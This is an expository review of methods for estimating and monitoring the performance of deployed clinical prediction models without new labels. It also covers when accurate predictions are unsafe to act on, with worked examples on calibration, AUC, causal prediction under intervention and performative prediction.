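Average thresholded confidence estimates the error rate on new cases without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-out cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of the held-out cases fall below, say 0.7. If 16% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 16%. The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold keeps matching the error rate, but the low-confidence cases don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. On the new ImageNet images, the estimate from a version of this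 method was off by only 0.8 points.

The method did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as new breeds of a known animal. Its average error was then 7 to 18 points across four image collections. Garg and colleagues also studied an artificial problem with one genuine feature and one shortcut. They proved that the method works if only the strength of the shortcut changes. The method can overestimate accuracy if the genuine feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

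Accuracy is often the wrong measure, especially for rare outcomes. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) describes confidence-based performance estimation, which can also estimate measures such as the detection rate. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to return. The average predicted risk is 40% for the flagged patients and 5% for the other 900. If the probabilities are right, about 40 flagged patients and 45 others will return, so the model will have caught 40 of 85, a detection rate of about 47%.

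The estimate is valid only if the probabilities stay calibrated on the new patients. In the home-care example they would not, but the estimate would stay the same.

To make the condition easier to satisfy, Białek and colleagues recalibrate the probabilities on old labelled cases weighted to resemble the new ones, a method they call PAPE. They proved that the estimate of accuracy is off by no more than the average gap between the recalibrated probabilities and the true frequencies in the new data. But nobody can measure that gap without labels for the new data, and reweighting is only sure to help under covariate shift.

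They tested PAPE on tasks such as predicting income from US census data. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators to labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance on 36,557 batches from 2017 and 2018. PAPE estimated accuracy, AUC and F1 better than all the alternatives they tried. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

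*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) simulated covariate shift and found that a model's average confidence often estimated its accuracy better than more complex methods did. However, the best method depended heavily on the case, and a hospital with no recent labels has little evidence about which method suits its own.

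Rare outcomes also distort a model's predicted probabilities. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about that class and underconfident about rare ones. Applying a single correction to all the probabilities can get the average right while widening the gap between classes. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on natural and medical images, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and it relies on corrections learned from old images still suiting the new ones.

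### D3M, an alarm based on disagreement

A hospital may not need an exact estimate of accuracy if it can get a reliable warning that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). Like some methods for deciding when a model should abstain, it relies on disagreement between models. Training and storing many models would be expensive, so D3M generates the alternatives from a single network:

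1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each possible answer, instead of one fixed set of scores. The model's actual prediction comes from averaging over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of held-out cases and samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, the developer calculates the share of cases on which it differs from the model's actual predictions, and records the highest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
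3. **Deploy.** The hospital collects a batch of new cases of the same size and calculates its maximum disagreement rate in the same way. If this exceeds a high quantile of the recorded rates, such as the 90th percentile, D3M raises an alarm.

For example, if 900 of the recorded rates are below 18%, a new batch with a rate of 25% triggers an alarm. The last two steps need no labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records.

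With the threshold at the 90th percentile, about one batch in ten should cause a false alarm even if nothing has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which they knew that the model did worse on the new cases. The heart-disease model came from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and they tested it on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The photo model met a new set of photographs collected to resemble the old ones. The third model looked for cancer in images of lymph-node tissue and met images from a new hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised the alarm:

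| Cases in each batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

On small batches of heart patients, the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points. Detectron, an older method, did better on batches of 50 heart patients (82%) and 50 photographs (83%), but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

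These figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful changes. A hospital cannot tune a detector to a change that has not happened yet. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded runs in which the false-alarm rate on unchanged data was 10% or higher, but a hospital could apply the same filter using only old data.

They then used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years. D3M, set to a false-alarm level of 5%, raised few alarms over that period, while other detectors raised more. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and applied it to groups that included more and more patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and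 D3M detected the fall about as well as the best alternatives. A change that large is easy to detect, so D3M's few alarms in the first test are better evidence for it.

D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to outcomes has not changed, so it can't detect the effect of the home-care service. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that D3M can fail even when the rule stays the same, if the original model is not accurate enough. Alternative models that fit the old data acceptably may then disagree with the original at least as much on old cases as on new ones. When this happens, D3M detects harm about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases the hospital collects. The alternatives also differ only in their last layer, so they may all share a shortcut that the earlier layers learned.

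### Checking a few cases

A few true labels can replace most of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show how in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use an automatic judge, such as a larger language model, to label many cases cheaply. People then check a small random sample, and the difference between the true and judged error rates in that sample corrects the judge's bias:

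estimated error = judged error on unchecked cases + (true error on checked cases − judged error on checked cases).

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 unchecked cases as errors. Among 200 checked cases, the true error rate is 9% and the judged rate is 6%. The judged rate is 3 points too low in the checked cases, so the corrected estimate for the unchecked cases is 6 + (9 − 6) = 9%.

The 200 checked cases alone would also have given 9%, but with a wider 95% margin of error, about 4 points. If the judge found 10 of the 18 true errors in the sample and wrongly reported 2 others, using its reports would reduce the margin to about 3.1 points. Without the judge, that precision would take about 326 checked cases. The judge's reports help because they can indicate that the sample is unusually easy or hard. If the judge had reported errors in only 5% of the checked cases, the sample would probably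 have been easier than average, and the estimate would have been 6 + (9 − 5) = 10%.

A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The full method limits this loss of precision by multiplying both judged rates by a weight calculated from recent cases. The weight falls towards zero if the judge's labels have little relation to the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the checked cases are a random sample of the current ones and that their labels are correct. They don't assume anything about the kind of shift, so the method can detect concept drift. But it requires someone who can determine the true label now, such as a pathologist checking whether an image shows cancer. Nobody can check today whether a patient will return within 90 days, so for the readmission model this method, like any other, can't be applied until the outcomes are known, and by then treatment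 may have changed them.

At each step, the method calculates a lower bound on the average error since release and an upper bound on the error rate before release. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long monitoring continues. Zhang and colleagues usually set that limit at 25%.

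In one case study, a small language model answered questions on general knowledge, common sense and medicine. Each monitoring step provided one answer with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the true labels. In a comparison of five judges, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest.

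Even the strongest judge therefore left a delay of about 170 steps, partly because the alarm uses the average since release, and 200 good steps at the start offset some of the later errors. Such an alarm suits a developer who doesn't want to stop a model over a brief dip, but it would be slow to detect a sudden failure after years of good results.

The delays were similar for an image classifier whose inputs became gradually noisier. Its average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

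### Reproducing the change on old cases

When new labels aren't available, another option is to find out what changed and make the same change to old cases that have labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their main example is a music-streaming service that predicts churn (which subscribers will not renew), where labels arrive after 37 days.

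Suppose the records show that subscribers are listening less. Perhaps they really are, in which case more of them will leave. Or perhaps the software has failed to match some subscribers to their listening history and has recorded zero for them, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed. Importance weighting assumes the first explanation. A method called optimal transport assumes the second: it pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old label, as if only the recording had changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and measured how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth:

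| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the developer would have done better to assume the score had not changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. To detect the faults, they use records that such software often keeps, such as whether it found a subscriber's profile and how old the listening data are. Their method then has four steps:

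1. Reproduce each fault in the old labelled data. If the software now fails to find the ages of 60% of subscribers and fills in a default, do the same to 60% of the old records.
2. Reweight the old records so that they match the current population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected.
3. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
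4. Repeat the test without one of the faults. The difference estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

The method requires knowing how the company's software produces its records, but not why subscribers leave. It also assumes that the old data cover the current population, and that subscribers who match on the unaffected inputs still have the same mix of other characteristics and outcomes.

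Leest and colleagues tested it by adding simulated faults to 15 real datasets, including subscriber records, taxi trips and loans. When values were missing from the subscriber data, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this error to 4.9 points, and reproducing both the fault and the population change reduced it to 3.0. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change was slightly better for estimating the F1 score on loans with missing values.

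These tests gave the method an advantage, because Leest and colleagues had introduced the faults themselves and so knew what to reproduce. In another experiment, they combined four faults and let the method identify only some of them. The estimates worsened as the method missed more faults, but on average they were still better than assuming no change.

They also followed the churn model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults. The size of a change was a poor guide to what needed repair. In week 6, for example, the software failed to find many subscribers' profiles, but fixing this would hardly have helped. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the fault most worth fixing. Without the adjustment for population changes, it would have estimated that fixing this error would make the model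 slightly worse.

The method missed the sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the churn rate almost doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish what caused the drop, which was in the original data before they simulated any faults. A company relying on their estimate would not have discovered the problem until the labels arrived 37 days later.

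## When is an accurate prediction unsafe to act on?

A hospital could harm patients by acting on a model's predictions even if it knew exactly how accurate the model was. This nearly happened in a mid-1990s project that trained models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

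*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The model's inputs described the patients but not their care, so the model associated the good results with asthma.

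Held-out testing rewards this pattern. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when doctors send them to intensive care, but 25% would die at home (these figures are invented). If a group's true death rate is q and a model estimates it as p, the expected squared error for each patient is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so q is 5%. The expected error is 0.0475 for an estimate of 5% and 0.0875 for an estimate of 25%. The 5% estimate therefore scores better on the test, even though acting on it would send these patients home, where 25 in every 100 would die instead of 5. A larger test set would only make the difference in scores clearer. External validation would not help either if doctors at the other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

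The 5% estimate is correct for the chance of death under the usual care, P(death | asthma). But the hospital needs to know the chance of death if it treats patients with asthma at home, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data with a model that adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each score on a graph. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, but it too gave asthma a score that lowered the predicted risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

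Doctors can repair such a model by changing the score for asthma. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining is less reliable, because the model may learn the same pattern from a related input, such as wheezing. The original researchers could have corrected their neural network for asthma too, but they could not see what else it had learned. Pregnant women also receive more aggressive treatment, for instance, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, although its AUC on one of their datasets was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network.

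Caruana (2017) later argued that even an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients would not make a model safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it. But inspection works only if the expert recognises the problem. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors already knew, but they might have missed a misleading rule that sounded plausible.

### When harm raises the AUC

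If the hospital had sent asthma patients home, far more of them would have died than the model predicted, and monitoring could have revealed the error. In other cases the harm makes a model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live long enough to justify them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

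Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. Suppose that the two groups are the same size, that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, and that it doubles six-month survival for fast ones from 20% to 40%:

| | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUC |
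|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model makes only two different predictions, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast ones. With 100 patients in each group, the AUC before the change is (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60. Afterwards it is (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71. Under the policy, 20 more of these 200 patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the patients harmed are those the model already predicted would die.

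Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its treatment threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release. They call it harmful if treating patients according to the model and threshold gives some group of patients worse expected outcomes than the previous policy did. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions.

To work out when this happens, they analyse a simple setting with one treatment and a model with one yes-or-no input, which splits patients into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, doctors treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

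They prove that the model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. The policy treats the group with the higher prediction. If nobody received treatment before, this group's probability rises or stays the same. If everybody did, the other group's probability falls or stays the same. Either way, the gap between the groups doesn't narrow, so the model's ability to rank patients, measured by the AUC, doesn't decline. If treatment lowers the probability in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls.

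They also prove that the policy is harmful exactly when it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it or gives treatment to a group harmed by it. Neither result involves the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC before release, even in external validation, cannot guarantee that the policy will help.

In this setting, someone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether the new one did harm:

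| Who receives treatment under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

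The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row. The last row includes a common use of prediction, giving a preventive drug to people at high risk. Suppose 100 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 5% risk, with none of them on the drug. If a clinic gives the drug to the first group and halves their risk, heart attacks fall from 25 to 15, but the AUC also falls, from 0.67 to 0.59, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might stop giving the drug even though it was preventing ten heart attacks.

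Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a fall like this could help explain results such as the low AUC that the University of Michigan team found for Epic's sepsis model. In that case, the timing of the labels is a better-supported explanation, because the AUC depended heavily on which predictions were counted.

They also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment was beneficial on average and worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem doesn't require extreme conditions, but because the data are artificial, they don't show how common it is in hospitals. Some real policies have the same form. For example, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who are expected to do badly.

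Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking whether a model that a hospital has already introduced without proper evaluation may have done harm. Hospitals should not rely on it to approve new models. Its assumptions rarely hold exactly, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and an unrelated change in the patients can also affect the AUC.

### What calibration would have shown

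A calibration check would have detected the change in the radiotherapy case. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, and only 20% did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. In their setting, the change in a group's survival is

(treated after − treated before) × (survival with treatment − survival without it),

where "treated" is 1 if the group receives treatment and 0 if it does not. For fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), or a fall of 20 percentage points. A model that was calibrated before release stays calibrated only if the product is zero for both groups. That means that each group either receives the same treatment as before or has a treatment that makes no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after release has therefore changed no group's probability of the outcome.

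Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from the slow tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

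Poor calibration after release doesn't show whether the policy did harm. The heart-attack model became poorly calibrated because the drug cut patients' risk from the predicted 20% to 10%. Restoring calibration doesn't make a harmful policy safe either. If the hospital updated the radiotherapy model to predict 20% survival for fast tumours, the model would be accurate again, but patients would still go without a treatment that helps them.

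With many inputs, good calibration is also weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because patients with different characteristics can receive the same prediction. If the policy raises survival for some of them and lowers it equally for others, their average survival will still match the prediction.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

A prediction can also mislead when the label is only a substitute for what the user wants to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

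At the hospital they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those above the 55th percentile went to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
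| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The model was about equally well calibrated on cost for Black and White patients, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, probably because they faced more barriers to care, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated their needs.

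To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Both models were reasonably good at identifying patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, so ordinary measures of accuracy barely showed how much the choice of label mattered.

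Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Developers can compare candidate labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for this on the same problem, using data from 1,024 patients. Such a method can help developers choose between labels, but only after someone suspects that cost is a poor measure of need and suggests an alternative.

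A better label still leaves open the causal question of which patients the programme would help most. The programme was meant for those patients, and its users assumed that they were the ones with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this assumption turns the problem into one of pure prediction. The assumption may be false. A patient with advanced disease may have very great needs that extra appointments can do little to reduce, while a patient with poorly controlled diabetes may gain a lot from them.

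### Why recording the treatment is not enough

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual ways of accounting for past treatment when it distorts predictions, and finds problems with all of them.

Developers can include treatment as an input, as in PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular disease risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes drugs for high blood pressure, it estimates a risk of 11%. Changing only the drug entry from yes to no lowers the estimate to 8%. It would be dangerous to conclude that she should stop taking the drugs. People who take them have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but is not one of the model's inputs.

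Other developers train only on patients who had the same treatment. This has the same weakness, because doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used data only from treated patients, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start the treatment.

The remaining option is to ignore treatment, as the pneumonia researchers did. The predictions then describe risk under past care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started taking statins later. A person may therefore appear at low risk partly because similar people went on to take the drug.

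### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that a model for treatment decisions predict the outcome under each option the doctor is considering, P(Y | X, do(A = a)), where A is the treatment and a is one of the options. This is called prediction under intervention. For a patient with a fast tumour, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without.

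Estimating these figures from ordinary patient records usually requires three assumptions, which Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) identify in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*:

- **Consistency.** The treatment in the records is the same as the one the doctor is considering. If "home visit" once meant an hour with a nurse and now means a phone call, the old results don't apply.
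- **Exchangeability.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who received the treatment and those who did not would have had the same risk under the same treatment. Past high blood pressure violated this assumption in PREDICT.
- **Positivity.** Patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each option.

The radiotherapy hospital's data violate positivity because the hospital treated everyone. No algorithm could have learned from its records that survival would fall to 20% without treatment. That knowledge would have to come from another source, such as a trial or research on how tumours respond to radiation. Analysts can check positivity in the data, at least roughly, but they cannot check exchangeability this way because it concerns characteristics that nobody recorded.

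Lin and colleagues found only 13 papers on methods of this kind in health research up to 2019. Ten estimated both the risks and the treatment effects from observational data. The others included models that added treatment effects from clinical trials to an ordinary prediction. This reduces the risk of confounding, but it assumes that the treatment works as well in the patients the model is used for as it did in the trial volunteers.

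*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding trial results to a model can go wrong when doctors use it repeatedly. Suppose a man has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease, and a drug would cut this risk by a fifth, to 12%, entirely by lowering his blood pressure to 130. He takes the drug, and his pressure falls as expected. At his next visit, the model starts from 12%, the risk for someone with a pressure of 130, and then subtracts another fifth because he is on the drug. The resulting prediction of 9.6% is too low because it counts the same benefit twice.

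One solution is to keep using the blood pressure he had before treatment. That becomes impractical when many treatments affect many inputs, so Sperrin and colleagues also developed a model with two parts. An ordinary predictive model estimates the risk at the first visit, and a causal model then adjusts it for changes in factors such as blood pressure and weight. The parts are separate because a coefficient that improves prediction can mislead a decision. In ordinary models, for example, drugs for high blood pressure often appear to raise the risk, as they did in PREDICT.

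They applied their models to 4 million people in Britain. Predicted and observed risk differed by an average of about 0.5 percentage points in a model that fixed the effects of the risk factors at their causal values, and by about 0.1 in the two-part model. These figures compare predictions with outcomes under the care people actually received, so they cannot confirm what would have happened under other care. The two-part model also needs a correct diagram of which factors influence which. It assumes that treatments with the same effect on the risk factors have the same indirect effect on the disease, so that the same fall in blood pressure reduces risk equally whether it comes from exercise or a drug.

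### Estimating who benefits

A hospital with a limited supply of a treatment may care less about each patient's risk than about how much the treatment would change it. For patients with characteristics x, this conditional average treatment effect is

τ(x) = P(Y | x, do(treat)) − P(Y | x, do(don't treat)).

In the radiotherapy case, τ is 0 for slow tumours and 20 percentage points for fast ones. Ranking patients by τ gives radiotherapy to those with fast tumours, whereas ranking them by predicted survival gives it to those with slow ones. Treating only the patients with fast tumours keeps average survival at 50%, the same as when everyone received radiotherapy, with half as many treatments.

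Randomised trials are the safest source of such estimates because they assign treatment at random. Van Geloven and colleagues note that purely predictive methods are then enough, since a model trained on one arm of the trial predicts the outcome under that arm's treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice.

Estimating an effect also takes more data than estimating a risk. A hospital needs about 92 patients to measure a 40% survival rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. To measure the difference between survival rates of 40% and 20% with the same precision, it needs about 154 patients with the treatment and 154 without. It needs that many in each group for which it wants a separate estimate of the effect.

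The result of acting on a prediction is also harder to check than the prediction itself. A hospital can compare a patient's predicted risk with what happened to them, but it never sees the same patient both with and without treatment. It has to compare groups of treated and untreated patients, preferably assigned at random.

### Testing the use of a model

A hospital can avoid many of these assumptions by testing the decision to use the model in a cluster randomised trial. Researchers randomly give some doctors, wards or hospitals access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all the patients in each group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to use. The trial measures the model's effect on patients directly, so nobody needs to know why the outcome happens or how the predictions changed doctors' decisions.

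Comparing outcomes before and after release is less reliable, because a new drug or a milder winter could change them at the same time. If individual patients are randomised, a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may also change how they treat similar patients without predictions, which would make the two arms more alike.

Randomising in clusters requires more patients, because those in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number is multiplied by

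1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in survival from 50% to 40%. If the trial instead randomised wards of 100 patients, with a within-ward correlation of 0.02, the multiplier would be 2.98 and each arm would need about 1,150 patients, or 12 wards.

The trial estimates an average effect, so researchers still have to examine subgroups to find out whether the model helps some patients and harms others. The result is also for one version of the model, used with a particular threshold by a particular group of users. If the developer releases a new version, researchers can't tell from the old trial what effect the new one will have.

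*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) studies what can be inferred when each patient's outcome is known under only one model. It assumes, among other things, that people trust a better-performing model more, and that greater trust improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. This is plausible for an alert that a patient has a treatable disease, but it would fail in the radiotherapy case, where greater trust in a correct prediction of early death would lead doctors to withhold a useful treatment more often.

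### Decisions that need only a prediction

Some decisions need only an accurate prediction, because the action does not affect the predicted outcome. Examples include carrying an umbrella and keeping hospital beds free. Van Geloven and colleagues add care planning and psychological support.

Preventive drugs are an intermediate case. If trials have shown that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter at every level of risk, it prevents five heart attacks among 100 people with a 20% risk and one among 100 people with a 4% risk. A doctor can then use predicted risk to decide who should take it first. The trials supply the causal knowledge, but the model has to predict the risk without the drug, which QRISK3 does not quite do.

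Whether an accurate prediction is safe to act on depends on how people use it, so a hospital cannot settle the question when it buys the model. Van Geloven and colleagues quote a warning from 1987 that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". A doctor may use a survival estimate only to help a family prepare for a death. If the family then decides against further treatment because of the estimate, its accuracy under past care is no longer enough to make it safe, because it now informs a treatment decision.

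## How can a model be monitored when its predictions change the outcomes?

A model can appear to lose accuracy when people act on its predictions and prevent the outcome. Suppose a readmission model flags 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would return if they received only the usual care. The hospital arranges follow-up for all 100, which halves their risk, so only 30 return. The model's precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who return, appears to fall from 60% in testing to 30%. If 45 of the other 900 patients return, its detection rate, meaning the share of returning patients it flagged, also appears to fall, from 60/105 (57%) to 30/75 (40%). The model still ranks and scores patients just as well as before, and both measures fell because the hospital prevented 30 readmissions.

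Retraining on these records would do harm. The new model would estimate the flagged patients' risk at 30%. If the hospital follows up only patients with an estimated risk above 50%, it would stop following up these patients, and 60 in every 100 would again return.

The hospital can't tell from its records alone that this reasoning is wrong. If follow-up did nothing but a new drug had cut the flagged patients' risk to 30%, the hospital would see the same figures: 100 flagged, 100 followed up, 30 returned. In that case, the model really would overestimate risk and need retraining. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital has to know whether follow-up works.

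*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) tested how large the distortion can become, using a published model and real patient records to simulate clinicians who treated more of the flagged patients and prevented more of their bad outcomes. As both rates approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions never changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with the outcome tend to have lower scores than those without it, which happened here because treatment prevented the outcome in high-scoring patients. No real treatment works that well, so 0.24 is an extreme case.

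Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such predictions self-negating, in contrast to self-fulfilling ones like those of the radiotherapy model.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of models that influence what they predict. Ordinary theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution P. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

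PR(θ) = E[L(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) is drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases used to score them. D(θ) describes the result of an intervention, setting the model to θ, so developers cannot read it directly from data collected under an earlier model.

Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the previous one produced. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

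Take a group of similar patients whose risk is 60% without follow-up and 30% with it. Suppose clinicians act more often on higher estimates, so that the share they follow up equals the predicted risk p. The share who return is then 0.6 − 0.3p, and repeated retraining goes like this:

| Model | Predicted risk and share followed up | Share who return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 42% |
| Retrained once | 42% | 47.4% |
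| Retrained twice | 47.4% | 45.8% |
| After many rounds | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The last model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but more patients return under it than under the original. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) warns that a stable score can make a high risk look moderate because treatment has already reduced it, which can lead to milder treatment than the patient needs. Comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes that follow them will not expose the problem, because a stable model's optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025).

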